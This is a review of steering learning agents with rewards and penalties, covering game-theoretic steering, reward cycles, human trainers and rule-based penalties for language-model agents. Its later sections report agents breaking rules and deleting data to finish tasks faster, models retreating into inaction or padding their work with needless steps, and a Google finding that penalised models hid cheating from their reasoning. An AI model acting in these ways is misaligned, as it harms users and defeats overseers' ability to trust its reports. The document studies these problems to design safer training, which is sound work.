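Payments alone may fail to steer players to an equilibrium that requires them to randomise. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two players who like to match each other's choices. The principal wants them to match as seldom as an equilibrium allows, so both must choose at random. She cannot achieve this with payments that vanish on average. If she can also privately recommend an action to each player, she can reward them for following her recommendations, and the earlier method works again.

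### When the principal sees only what happened

The principal sees every player's choice in a one-shot game, but in a game with several stages, some choices never come up. For example, if the first hunter goes home, nobody finds out whether the second would have stayed.

If the principal could see each player's full plan, including what the player would have done in situations that didn't arise, a fixed limit on the payment per round would still be enough to steer the players. Zhang and colleagues then set the payment as the sum of three terms. The first is a small bonus for following the target plan. The second adjusts the player's reward to what it would have been if everyone else had followed their target plans. The third is just large enough to keep the total from going below zero.

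If she sees only the actual course of play, no fixed limit works for every game. In one example with 20 players, each round is one of 21 equally likely situations. Each player has one situation in which he alone chooses, and he gets 0.5 for gathering or nothing for hunting. In the remaining one, all 20 choose in turn, starting with a random player. If all hunt, each gets 1, but as soon as one gathers, the round ends and nobody gets anything. No player can tell which situation he is in.

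Everyone hunting and everyone gathering are both equilibria. Suppose everyone gathers and the principal wants one player to switch. Gathering gets him 0.5 in one round out of 21. She could reward him for hunting when he is alone, but she would have to keep doing so after everyone had switched. The only bonus that would end once everyone hunts is one for starting a group hunt that the next player abandons. He could earn it in only one round out of 420, so it would have to be more than 10 to outweigh gathering, although no reward in the game exceeds 1. With more players, it would have to be even larger.

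Zhang and colleagues therefore let the largest payment grow with the number of rounds, T. Average payments still go to zero, but the bound on them shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The problem may be less serious in practice, because a payment limit of 8 or less was enough to bring the learners exactly to the equilibrium in most of the games they tested.

A penalty would be much simpler here. If the principal could charge 0.6 for gathering alone, a player on his own would lose 0.1 by gathering and nothing by hunting. In the group situation, hunting is never worse than gathering anyway. Everyone would learn to hunt, and the principal would no longer have to charge anyone. Zhang and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring payments to be non-negative.

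### Targets that are not equilibria

Penalties matter most when the players would abandon the target without incentives. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two prisoners can keep silent or inform on the other. Ma and colleagues use a version in which each loses 2 if both keep silent and 4 if both inform. If only one informs, he loses 1 and the other loses 5. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform, although both would prefer that they both kept silent.

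Suppose the principal wants both prisoners to keep silent. Each could then reduce his loss from 2 to 1 by informing. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, a principal who can only pay bonuses must give each prisoner at least 1 in every silent round, or 2 in total. The table shows one prisoner's losses under three schemes with slightly stronger incentives.

| Prisoner's choice | Other's choice | Original loss | Bonus of 1.5 for silence | Fine of 1.5 for informing | Ma and colleagues' redesign |
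|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Informs | Silent | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Silent | Informs | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Informs | Informs | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

The bonus and the fine lead to the same choices because their columns differ by 1.5 in every row. But when both prisoners are silent, the principal pays 3 a round under the bonus, while nobody pays anything under the fine.

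Ma and colleagues leave the payoffs for the target combination of actions unchanged and alter the other payoffs until each player does better by choosing their target action, whatever the other players do. As with penalties on a single learner, payoffs are altered only when someone deviates from the target, so the total change to payoffs grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even though the target isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

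The redesign combines a penalty with a reward. If only one prisoner informs, he loses 1.5 more than before, and the silent one loses 3.5 less. The reward is necessary because the redesign keeps all losses within the game's original range of 1 to 5. A silent prisoner already loses 5 when the other informs, so no penalty within that range could make informing worse than staying silent.

The next table gives their simulation results, averaged over five runs. The cost is the total change to both prisoners' losses. The last column shows what bonuses would cost at the minimum price of 2 for the same number of silent rounds.

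| Rounds | Both silent | Cost per round | Total cost | Cost with bonuses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 7,100 | 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 28,000 | 188,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.09 | 90,000 | 1,960,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.03 | 300,000 | 19,800,000 |

After 10,000 rounds, the redesign has already cost less than the bonuses, even though each round in which only one prisoner informs costs 5. After ten million rounds, it has cost about 1/66 as much.

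Learners with more actions take longer to steer. In another simulation, two farmers share a pasture, and each chooses to graze between 0 and 15 sheep. They reached the target of 10 sheep each in 41% of the first 10,000 rounds, but in 98% of 10 million rounds.

Unlike the student in the earlier example, the prisoners have no reason to leave when the principal uses penalties. Each would lose 4 if left alone but loses only 2 with a fine. The same is true in any game where the target is better for every player than the outcome they would reach on their own. The method does not require such a target, though, and Ma and colleagues point out that a malicious designer could use the method to force players into an outcome that benefits only the designer.

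The method is less effective when the target is already the worst possible outcome for someone. Suppose the designer wants one rock-paper-scissors player always to choose rock and the other always to choose paper. The first player would lose every round, so if rewards must stay within the game's normal range, the designer can't threaten him with anything worse. Instead, the designer has to make rock more rewarding at first, then withdraw the incentive slowly enough that its total keeps growing faster than the players' regret. At one fading rate, the players reached the target in 88% of ten million rounds, at a cost of 0.40 a round.

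### When the principal doesn't know how the players learn

The guarantees for no-regret learners hold for a wide range of behaviour, but they are little help to the principal in reaching the target quickly. People may also not be no-regret learners. Huang and colleagues point out that people overweight recent experience, whereas no-regret learning usually requires careful use of the whole history. They study *Markovian* learners, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards.

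The principal has a list of possible learning rules and knows that one of them is correct. She can offer only bonuses and has a single run with the learners, but she can practise beforehand on simulations of every rule on her list. She wants to end the run close to the target at a low total cost.

In one experiment, two learners play the stag hunt for 500 steps, and their average learning rate is either 0.7 or 1.0. Huang and colleagues trained one steering strategy for each rate, and a third that updates its probability for each rate as it observes the learners. The table shows how often each strategy got within 0.01 of the best total payoff, and its average total cost.

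| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Revises its estimate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A principal who wrongly assumes that the learners are slow overpays by almost half. If she wrongly assumes that they are fast, she saves some money but usually fails. With the strategy of revising her estimate, she largely avoids both problems, though she still fails with slow learners about one time in eight.

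Tracking every possibility becomes impractical when there are many of them. A second experiment has ten learners, each of which can be one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. Some types are "avaricious" and learn more slowly when the principal pays them a lot, which prolongs the payments. They behave just like the others when bonuses are small, so the principal must pay enough to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues trained a strategy that first identifies each learner's type and then steers. It identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while randomly varying the bonuses took more than 300.

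Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a common family of learning rules, suitable bonuses can bring the learners as close as the principal likes to the best outcome for her goal. This requires enough time and large enough bonuses, and the learners must start with some chance of choosing every action. The outcome needn't be an equilibrium, because only the final policy counts, but the learners may abandon a non-equilibrium outcome when the bonuses stop.

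### Adding information, and letting players pay each other

A principal who knows something the players don't can steer them with that knowledge as well as with money. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who decide whether to invest without knowing whether times are good or bad. The principal knows which it is and commits in advance to a rule for sending public signals. She wants both players to invest in every round.

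Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and investing together pays each player 0.3 in good times and −0.7 in bad times. A player who invests alone gets 0.2, and a player who doesn't invest gets nothing. Investing together loses each player 0.2 on average. Signals can help the players distinguish good times from bad, but the expected payoff from investing together still averages −0.2 across the signals. It must therefore be negative after at least one signal, so signals alone can't make both players invest every time.

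Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that adding payments whose average shrinks to zero over time may not be enough either, in which case the principal must keep paying. In this example, a little over 0.2 per player per round is enough if she sends no informative signals. Covering the loss in bad times, as their own scheme does, would take more than 0.7.

A fine of a little over 0.2 for not investing would also work, and she would rarely collect it. But unlike the prisoners, these players would be worse off than if she had left them alone, and they would leave if they could.

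Information can still speed up learning. Yorulmaz and colleagues have the players compute the best response to the principal's signals before the first round and start learning from it. This reduces the bound on how often they miss the target, but only by a constant factor.

Players can also give each other incentives. In research on *opponent shaping*, which includes a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues, agents learn to influence one another's learning by handing out rewards. Huang and colleagues explain that these agents act in their own interests, whereas a principal outside the game steers everyone towards one goal. But self-interested payments can sometimes serve the whole group. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) describes work from 2025 by Scheid and colleagues on players connected in a tree, where payments between neighbours are enough to bring everyone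 to the best joint action.

### Populations that learn by imitation

In a large population, people may learn by copying those who do better, without estimating the value of each action. An institution that wants them to cooperate can change its incentives as cooperation spreads. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) shows why switching from rewards to penalties once cooperation reaches a threshold can succeed with a budget too small for either incentive to work alone.

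In their model, random groups of five play a *public goods game*. Each cooperator pays 1 into a pool, and defectors pay nothing. The pool doubles, and all five members share it equally. A cooperator gets back only 2/5 of his contribution, so defecting is worth 0.6 more than cooperating, whatever the others do. The institution has a budget of δ per person, which it divides equally among the cooperators as rewards or among the defectors as penalties.

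If a fraction x of the population cooperates, the average reward for cooperating is

δ × (1 − (1 − x)⁵)/x.

The average reward for cooperating is close to 5δ when cooperators are rare, because one cooperator usually gets the whole group's budget. It falls to δ when everybody cooperates. The average penalty for defecting follows the same formula with x and 1 − x exchanged, so it rises from δ to 5δ as cooperators become more common. Cooperation spreads whenever the incentive exceeds 0.6.

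Suppose δ is 0.35. With rewards alone, cooperation spreads from almost nothing to about 57% and stops there, because the reward has become too small. With penalties alone, it spreads to everyone, but only if more than about 43% cooperate at the start. An institution that starts with rewards and switches to penalties once 50% cooperate takes cooperation from almost nothing to 100%.

To reach full cooperation from any starting point, either incentive alone needs a budget of 0.6 per person. With the switch, the hardest point is at 50% cooperation, where the incentive is about 1.94δ, so 0.31 per person is enough. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues prove that switching gives cooperators the largest possible advantage at every stage. The best time to switch is at 50% if a unit of money buys as much reward as penalty, and earlier if it buys more penalty. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on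 how much the pool grows.

Their institution spends a set budget, so the strength of the incentive varies. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023) instead fixes the strength and lets the cost vary. Here, the institution either raises every cooperator's payoff by θ or lowers every defector's by θ. Both change the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting by the same amount, so behaviour develops the same way and the institution can use whichever is cheaper at the time.

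With a population of 100 and θ = 1.1, the mixed scheme costs at most 55 per generation, when half the population cooperates, while either incentive alone can cost up to 108.9. If a unit of money buys twice as much penalty as reward, the institution should switch from rewards to penalties when about a third of the population cooperates.

Duong and colleagues also allow for chance, so a defector can reappear after everyone has begun to cooperate, and people sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. The incentive needed then depends on how strongly people respond to differences in payoffs. In a population of 100 where helping another person costs 1 and gives that person 2, an incentive of about 1.07 is enough for 99% cooperation in the long run if people respond strongly (a selection strength of 1 in the model). If they respond a hundredth as strongly, the incentive has to be about 5.7.

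## When harmful actions go unpenalised

Rewarding only the target action doesn't change how the learner ranks the other actions, so if the reward fails to make the learner choose the target, it may choose the action the principal likes least.

The theorems in favour of the target-only bonus don't account for the harm other actions can do. In the model of Chen, Kung and colleagues, the principal cares only about how often the learner selects the target, so she loses only time while waiting for poor results to turn the learner away from a rival action. If that action is harmful, the learner does damage each time it selects it during the wait.

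### When the bonus is too small

In the classroom example, the student values checking his answers (g) at 0.4, handing the work in unchecked (n) at 0.5 and copying (h) at 0.7. The teacher values them at 1, 0.8 and −1. If she only adds a bonus of 0.2 to g, its value to him rises to 0.6 and he still copies. If she also adds a penalty of 0.3 to h, its value to him falls to 0.4 and he checks his answers.

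The penalty helps by narrowing the gap that the bonus has to close. Without a penalty, copying is the best alternative and the gap is 0.3. A penalty of 0.2 puts copying level with n, which reduces the gap to 0.1. A larger penalty doesn't narrow it further, because n is then the best alternative.

The penalty also changes what happens on a bad day. Suppose the student likes checking less when the homework is long. The teacher could offer 0.4 on g alone, or 0.2 on g together with the penalty of 0.3 on h. He stops checking at the same point under both designs, when checking is worth less than 0.3 to him. Under the bonus alone, he then copies. Under the combined design, he hands the work in unchecked. If this happens in one round out of ten, the teacher averages

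0.9 × (1 − 0.4) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.44

with the bonus alone, and

0.9 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.80

with the combined design. Half of the difference comes from the smaller bonus and half from the better fallback action.

She would have much less reason to add the penalty if the student's favourite alternative were harmless. If he valued copying at 0.45, he would fall back on n even without the penalty, and she would lose very little if the bonus failed.

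To set the penalty, the teacher has to know which action is harmful, but only roughly how much the student likes it. Any penalty above 0.2 puts copying below n, and a much larger one leads to the same choices. A bonus has to be set more precisely, because she gives away any excess every time it works.

### When the learner's choices are partly random

So far, the student has always taken the action with the largest total. Many learners are less consistent. A common model of them is the *softmax rule*, under which the learner picks action i with probability

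exp((vᵢ + Δᵢ)/τ) ÷ [exp((v₁ + Δ₁)/τ) + … + exp((vₙ + Δₙ)/τ)].

The *temperature* τ controls how random the choices are. The learner nearly always takes the action with the largest total when τ is close to zero, and chooses almost evenly among the actions when τ is high. As before, adding the same constant to every incentive doesn't change the probability of each choice.

The table shows what the student does at a temperature of 0.1. The last column gives the teacher's average value per round after paying the bonuses, assuming she gains nothing from the penalties.

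| Incentives | Checks (g) | Hands in unchecked (n) | Copies (h) | Bonus paid per round | Teacher's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.35 on g | 59.2% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 on g, −0.35 on h | 90.9% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 on g | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| −0.7 on h | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.84 |

A bonus of 0.35 would be enough for a student who always chose the action with the largest total. This student still copies 36% of the time, because g's total is only 0.05 higher than h's. Under the softmax rule, the odds of g against h depend only on that margin. A margin of 0.05 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, and a margin of 0.4 gives about 55 to 1.

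The teacher can widen the margin to 0.4 by penalising copying or by doubling the bonus. Either way, the student copies less than 2% of the time. But with the larger bonus, she gives twice as much each time he checks his answers, while she applies the penalty in only about one round out of 60.

The advantage of the penalty grows with the harm. Suppose one case of copying could get the whole class's results cancelled, so the teacher wants it to happen in at most one round in 10,000. A bonus alone would have to be about 1.22, which is more than checking is worth to her. If she kept the bonus at 0.35, a penalty of about 0.86 on copying would be enough.

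In the last row, she pays nothing and does best, because unchecked work is worth nearly as much to her as checked work. If she valued unchecked work at 0.2 instead of 0.8, her average would fall to 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the combined design. The student does worst under the penalty alone, so it works only if he can't easily leave.

### Rewards that make it pay to go in circles

When a task takes several steps, a learner rewarded only for the last one may take a long time to find it. Designers therefore often reward progress along the way. If they don't also penalise going backwards, the learner can get more reward by repeating part of the task than by finishing it.

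In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because it collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path into the house. In their version of the task, the house is four steps away and a day lasts at most ten steps. If Fido gets one biscuit for each step forward and nothing for a step back, he gets four biscuits for going straight in. He gets seven if he walks up to the door, steps back and forward three times, and then goes in.

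A loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a total reward above zero is called a *positive reward cycle*. The term goes back to the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues on potential-based shaping. Fido's owner can remove the cycle by giving biscuits only for entering the house, or by making the penalty for each step back at least as large as the reward for a step forward. A bonus only on the final step therefore avoids this problem, while bonuses on many actions with no penalties risk it.

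If the agent made only one choice, the owner could avoid penalties by adding the same amount to every incentive until none was negative. When the agent takes many steps, doing this would make pacing back and forth rewarding again. If a step forward earns 1 and a step back loses 1, pacing earns nothing. Adding 1 to both makes them worth 2 and 0, so each step forward and back earns a total of 2.

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, makes the charges and rewards balance for every possible loop. For Fido, the potential could be the number of steps he has taken along the path. Suppose a learner leaves state s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and returns to s₀ after n steps. Without discounting (γ = 1), the added rewards come to

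(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels, whatever the route.

With discounting, a reward that comes t steps later counts for only γᵗ as much. The step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ then contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The terms in the middle still cancel, which leaves

γⁿΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is positive, this is a small loss. However, the loop also delays the rest of the task, where the added rewards total −Φ(s₀) if the potential is zero at the end. A delay of n steps discounts that total to −γⁿΦ(s₀). The loop's loss and this discounted total add up to −Φ(s₀), the same as without the loop.

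For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and Fido is two steps along the path. Moving forward adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Moving back again adds 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, which counts as −1.08 because it comes one step later. Together, the two moves add −0.38. The −2 he would have received in total without the loop now comes two steps later and counts as −1.62, so his total is still −2. The shaping gives him no extra reason to pace or to avoid pacing, so only the task's own rewards determine whether pacing is worthwhile.

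Other ways of charging for distance don't have this property. Sometimes a learner has to move away from its goal, for instance to fetch a key. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, study a penalty that the learner pays at every step and that grows with its distance from the target. Fetching the key then costs something that the learner never gets back, so a large enough penalty can make the task not worth finishing. They prove that the learner gives up at most

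βC/(1 − γ)

of the original reward, where C is the largest possible penalty and β is the weight that the designer gives it.

In a grid world where the learner must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a penalty weight of 0.01 raised the success rate after two million steps from 90.5% to 98%, averaged over three training runs. The proof doesn't explain this result. The largest penalty before weighting is about 6.9, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the learner could lose up to 6.9 in total, several times the reward of 1 for finishing. The small penalty seems to have been harmless and useful in this task, but the designers couldn't have known that in advance from the bound.

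### People as trainers

Ho and colleagues studied whether people avoid reward cycles when they teach. The setting is a garden, drawn as a grid of nine tiles. The path runs up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds.

In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take a single step. They rated each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishments and rewards to nothing. Ho and colleagues used these judgments to identify cycles by the participants' own standards, and found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. A dog that walked a six-step loop, partway along the path and back through the flowerbeds, would earn 1.20 on average, even with the punishments for trampling the flowers.

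Most participants followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen judged the tile the dog stepped on, so they rewarded the dog for walking along the path even in the wrong direction. Both patterns create cycles. The results were nearly the same when another 80 people did the task with only one type of feedback. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used only physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who used only verbal feedback.

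Teachers might begin with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned. To test this, Ho and colleagues had people teach a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. The teachers reduced their rewards, but slowly. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step loop still earned the dog 0.67. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not reliably above zero, although the teachers were still rewarding each correct step on the path.

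The last three studies, with 180 people each, used learners that actually responded to feedback. Some learners tried to collect as much reward as possible. Others treated each reward or punishment as a signal of whether the step was correct, and used these signals to infer what the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the second kind into the house. The reward-maximising learners often paced outside.

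The teachers didn't cut their rewards when a learner exploited them. In one study, they even gave larger rewards to the learners that were best at exploiting them. People tended to be worse at training algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

Reward-maximising learners could still be taught by rewarding the target and penalising harmful actions. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards. This teacher succeeded with every kind of learner, whether it maximised reward or treated feedback as information.

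Real teachers may do somewhat better than these participants, because the participants could give praise and treats freely and had little reason to limit them, and the learners had no wish of their own to get into the house. But the pattern was the same when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog. People seem to keep expecting a learner to understand what they mean, even when it plainly doesn't.

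### What silence means

A learner that treats feedback as a message must also interpret the absence of feedback. Robert Loftin and colleagues studied this in a 2014 paper on training virtual agents. Some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence means the action was wrong. Silence means the opposite when it comes from others, who punish mistakes and ignore correct actions.

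Suppose a learner thinks an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the trainer then says nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the action was right depends on how often the trainer is silent after right actions and how often after wrong ones.

| Trainer | Silent after right actions | Silent after wrong actions | Chance that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 20% | 90% | 18% |
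| Mostly punishes | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Equally silent after both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Loftin and colleagues built a learner that makes this kind of inference, and a second version that also infers the trainer's habits from past feedback. Both needed less feedback than learners that treated each response as an amount of reward. Those learners count silence as zero reward, so they miss the information in the first two rows.

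When only the target action earns a reward, a learner who knows this rule can infer that an unrewarded action was not the target, but not how harmful it was. If a teacher rewards only checked work, for example, she responds to neither unchecked work nor copying, so a student who has already decided not to check his answers can't tell that copying is much worse. Even a token penalty on copying would be enough to inform a student who wants to please her, but for a student who cares only about his total reward, the penalty has to be large enough to change which action is best.

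People naturally give feedback on more actions than a target-only bonus covers. In the first experiment with the dogs, only about a tenth of the responses were close to "doing nothing", and participants used rewards and punishments about equally. But they had to enter a response before continuing, which may have discouraged them from choosing "doing nothing".

### When penalties teach a learner to do nothing

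A penalty is harder to misunderstand, but a learner can often avoid it by not acting at all, just as the student did by dropping the class.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) covers this problem in language models that act on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a bank to settle a billing dispute. Such an agent should respect business hours and complete the bank's identity checks. A reward for settling the dispute doesn't teach it to follow these rules, and may even teach it to break them, since that is often quicker.

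One approach keeps the reward for success and adds incentives on individual actions. A program checks each action against a list of rules. It penalises an action that breaks a rule, such as making a call before completing a required step, and credits an action that meets an outstanding requirement.

The training method has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds, even if some of them broke rules. In both cases, penalties give the attempts that broke rules lower scores than those that didn't.

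Li and Shi tested this mainly on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Models rewarded only for success learned to do the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. With the added incentives, nearly all attempts were free of violations, and success rates remained high. This held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

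They also used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a real computer system, where it can do damage by deleting files or databases. The table gives averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| | Reward for success only | With penalties for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
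| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

The small difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The model took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't become safer by doing less. But because it rarely solved a task under either scheme, the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have to solve fewer tasks to avoid harm.

#### The inaction trap

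Suppose a model that attempts a task succeeds 10% of the time, for a reward of 1, and breaks a rule half the time, for a penalty of 0.3. Trying is worth 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The best policy is to try without breaking rules, which is worth 0.1. But doing nothing may be easier to learn than following the rules. Without a reward for success, trying can never be worth more than doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

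In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model proved mathematical theorems one step at a time while a program checked each step. When the only incentive was a penalty for each rejected step, the model's success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs. With an added reward for progress, one run reached 100%, but the other two still collapsed. Under three schemes that used only rewards, the model kept proving theorems in every run.

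These results are less favourable to penalties than those for the other tasks. One likely reason is that rejected steps are a normal part of searching for a proof, so the penalty discouraged something the model had to do. Harmful actions such as deleting a database are rarely necessary to complete a task.

Li and Shi draw four rules for designing penalties from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
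2. Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes tries the compliant action, and that it can't earn the credit by faking it.

On the simulated tasks, penalties alone didn't reliably produce a model that was both successful and compliant. The full method, which adds credits and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, did so consistently over five runs. It gradually withdraws the extra incentives once the model complies. In a related set of file-handling tasks, models that kept receiving these incentives became over-compliant and padded their attempts with unnecessary steps.

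The need for demonstrations was clearest in a task where the model had to read an access list and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The model never read the list, even when its instructions included the rule, so no credit could reinforce that step. Every method based on reward alone ended with no successes. With a single demonstration, the model succeeded every time, including on new examples.

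Incentives on actions can change behaviour even when the model almost never succeeds. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software bugs that were too hard for it. With a reward for success only, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With credits for testing and editing, and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the credits rewarded those actions directly. The penalised behaviours also became rarer, but the model still repaired almost none of the bugs.

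Rewarding progress can help too. When Li and Shi rewarded the theorem prover for each step that reduced the number of goals left to prove, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after 4.4 rounds of training on average, compared with 7.0 when only success was rewarded. They call this reward a potential but describe no matching penalty for steps that add goals. In principle, a model could therefore split a goal into pieces and collect a reward for closing each one. This doesn't seem to have caused trouble here, since the final success rate was 100%.

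#### What a rule can detect

The rules also have to fit the task. Li and Shi tested several sets of rules in a simulation of airline customer service, where the hard part is working out which of the permitted changes the customer wants. General rules, such as asking for confirmation before making a change, soon led the model to stop making changes at all. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not have this effect. But no set of rules did better on average than rewarding success alone, because none of them could be used to identify what the customer wanted.

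If no rule can recognise the right action, the designer could ask a language model to judge actions instead. Li and Shi had a model criticise its own attempts at some customer-service tasks, and penalised whatever it flagged. The model caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. Yet with a penalty based on these judgements, it still committed 0.94 violations per attempt and solved no tasks, whereas with the same penalty based on fixed rules, it committed 0.38 and solved a third of the tasks.

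Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false alarms, and describe the fixed rules as decisive in every run. The success figures don't quite support that, since an average of 0.33 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. On the airline tasks, the critic predicted failures much better than the rules did, but when Li and Shi used its verdicts as a reward, the model's score fell to zero.

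A penalty also acts only on what the designer detects. Google found this when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, an error that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) covers. A passage of Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that Google analysed to estimate the effect. Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

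## How rewards and penalties change what a learner discovers

Incentives also affect which actions a learner ever tries. This matters most for a learner that discovers rewards and penalties only by receiving them and includes them in its estimates, because it can't respond to a bonus it has never earned.

### Why charging for everything makes a learner explore

Suppose a learner has three actions that always give rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. It starts with an estimate of zero for each action, changes the estimate to the action's average reward after trying it, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The first action it tries gives a reward above zero, so it never tries the other two. If it makes its first choice at random, it has a two in three chance of missing the best action.

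Lowering every reward by 1 changes the rewards to −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. After the learner tries one action, its estimate for that action falls below zero. The untried actions still have estimates of zero, so it tries a second and then, for the same reason, the third. Having observed all three rewards, it settles on the best action.

A learner that received the original rewards but started with estimates of 1 would behave identically. Researchers call this *optimistic initialisation*. The learner's initial estimates are too high, so each action it tries falls short and it keeps trying new ones. A penalty on every action therefore has the same effect as optimism. Adding a bonus to every action has the same effect as pessimism. If every reward were 1 higher, the first action would give at least 1.4, and the untried ones would look even worse by comparison.

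To ensure that the learner finds the best action, the principal must make the net reward for every other action negative, which here takes a charge of more than 0.5. With a charge of 0.45, the second action still yields 0.05, and a learner that tries it before the best one stays with it. With a charge of 0.6, the learner abandons the two worse actions and stops searching once it finds the best one, which still yields 0.1.

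A target-only bonus doesn't have this effect, because a learner that starts with another action never discovers the bonus. Graded incentives, which reward each action according to its value to the principal, have the same weakness if they are all positive. The problem doesn't arise in Chen and colleagues' model, because the learner sees the bonuses before it chooses.

When a learner's actions affect what it faces next, it has to estimate the total of all later rewards, with distant ones discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the task never ends, a charge of 1 per step lowers the true long-run value of every action by

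1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose every step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A learner that starts with estimates of zero is then as optimistic as one that receives the original rewards and starts with estimates of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same penalty is equivalent to raising the starting estimates by 100.

### Finding a goal for the first time

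A principal who wants a learner to reach a goal can give it a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before that, or a penalty of 1 for every action until it arrives. Researchers call the first design *goal-reward* and the second *action-penalty*. Either can make the shortest route the best policy, but they differ greatly in how long the learner may take to first find the goal.

Earlier researchers had concluded that this first search could take exponentially long unless the designer improved the learning algorithm. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that the algorithm didn't need to change. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) reports that the search becomes tractable if the designer penalises the learner for each action or changes its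 starting estimates.

An example with a row of rooms shows why. The learner starts in the first room, and the last room is the exit. Each room has a door to the next one, and every room after the first also has a door back to the start. The learner uses *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate for each door. After using a door, the learner replaces that door's estimate with the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the room it enters.

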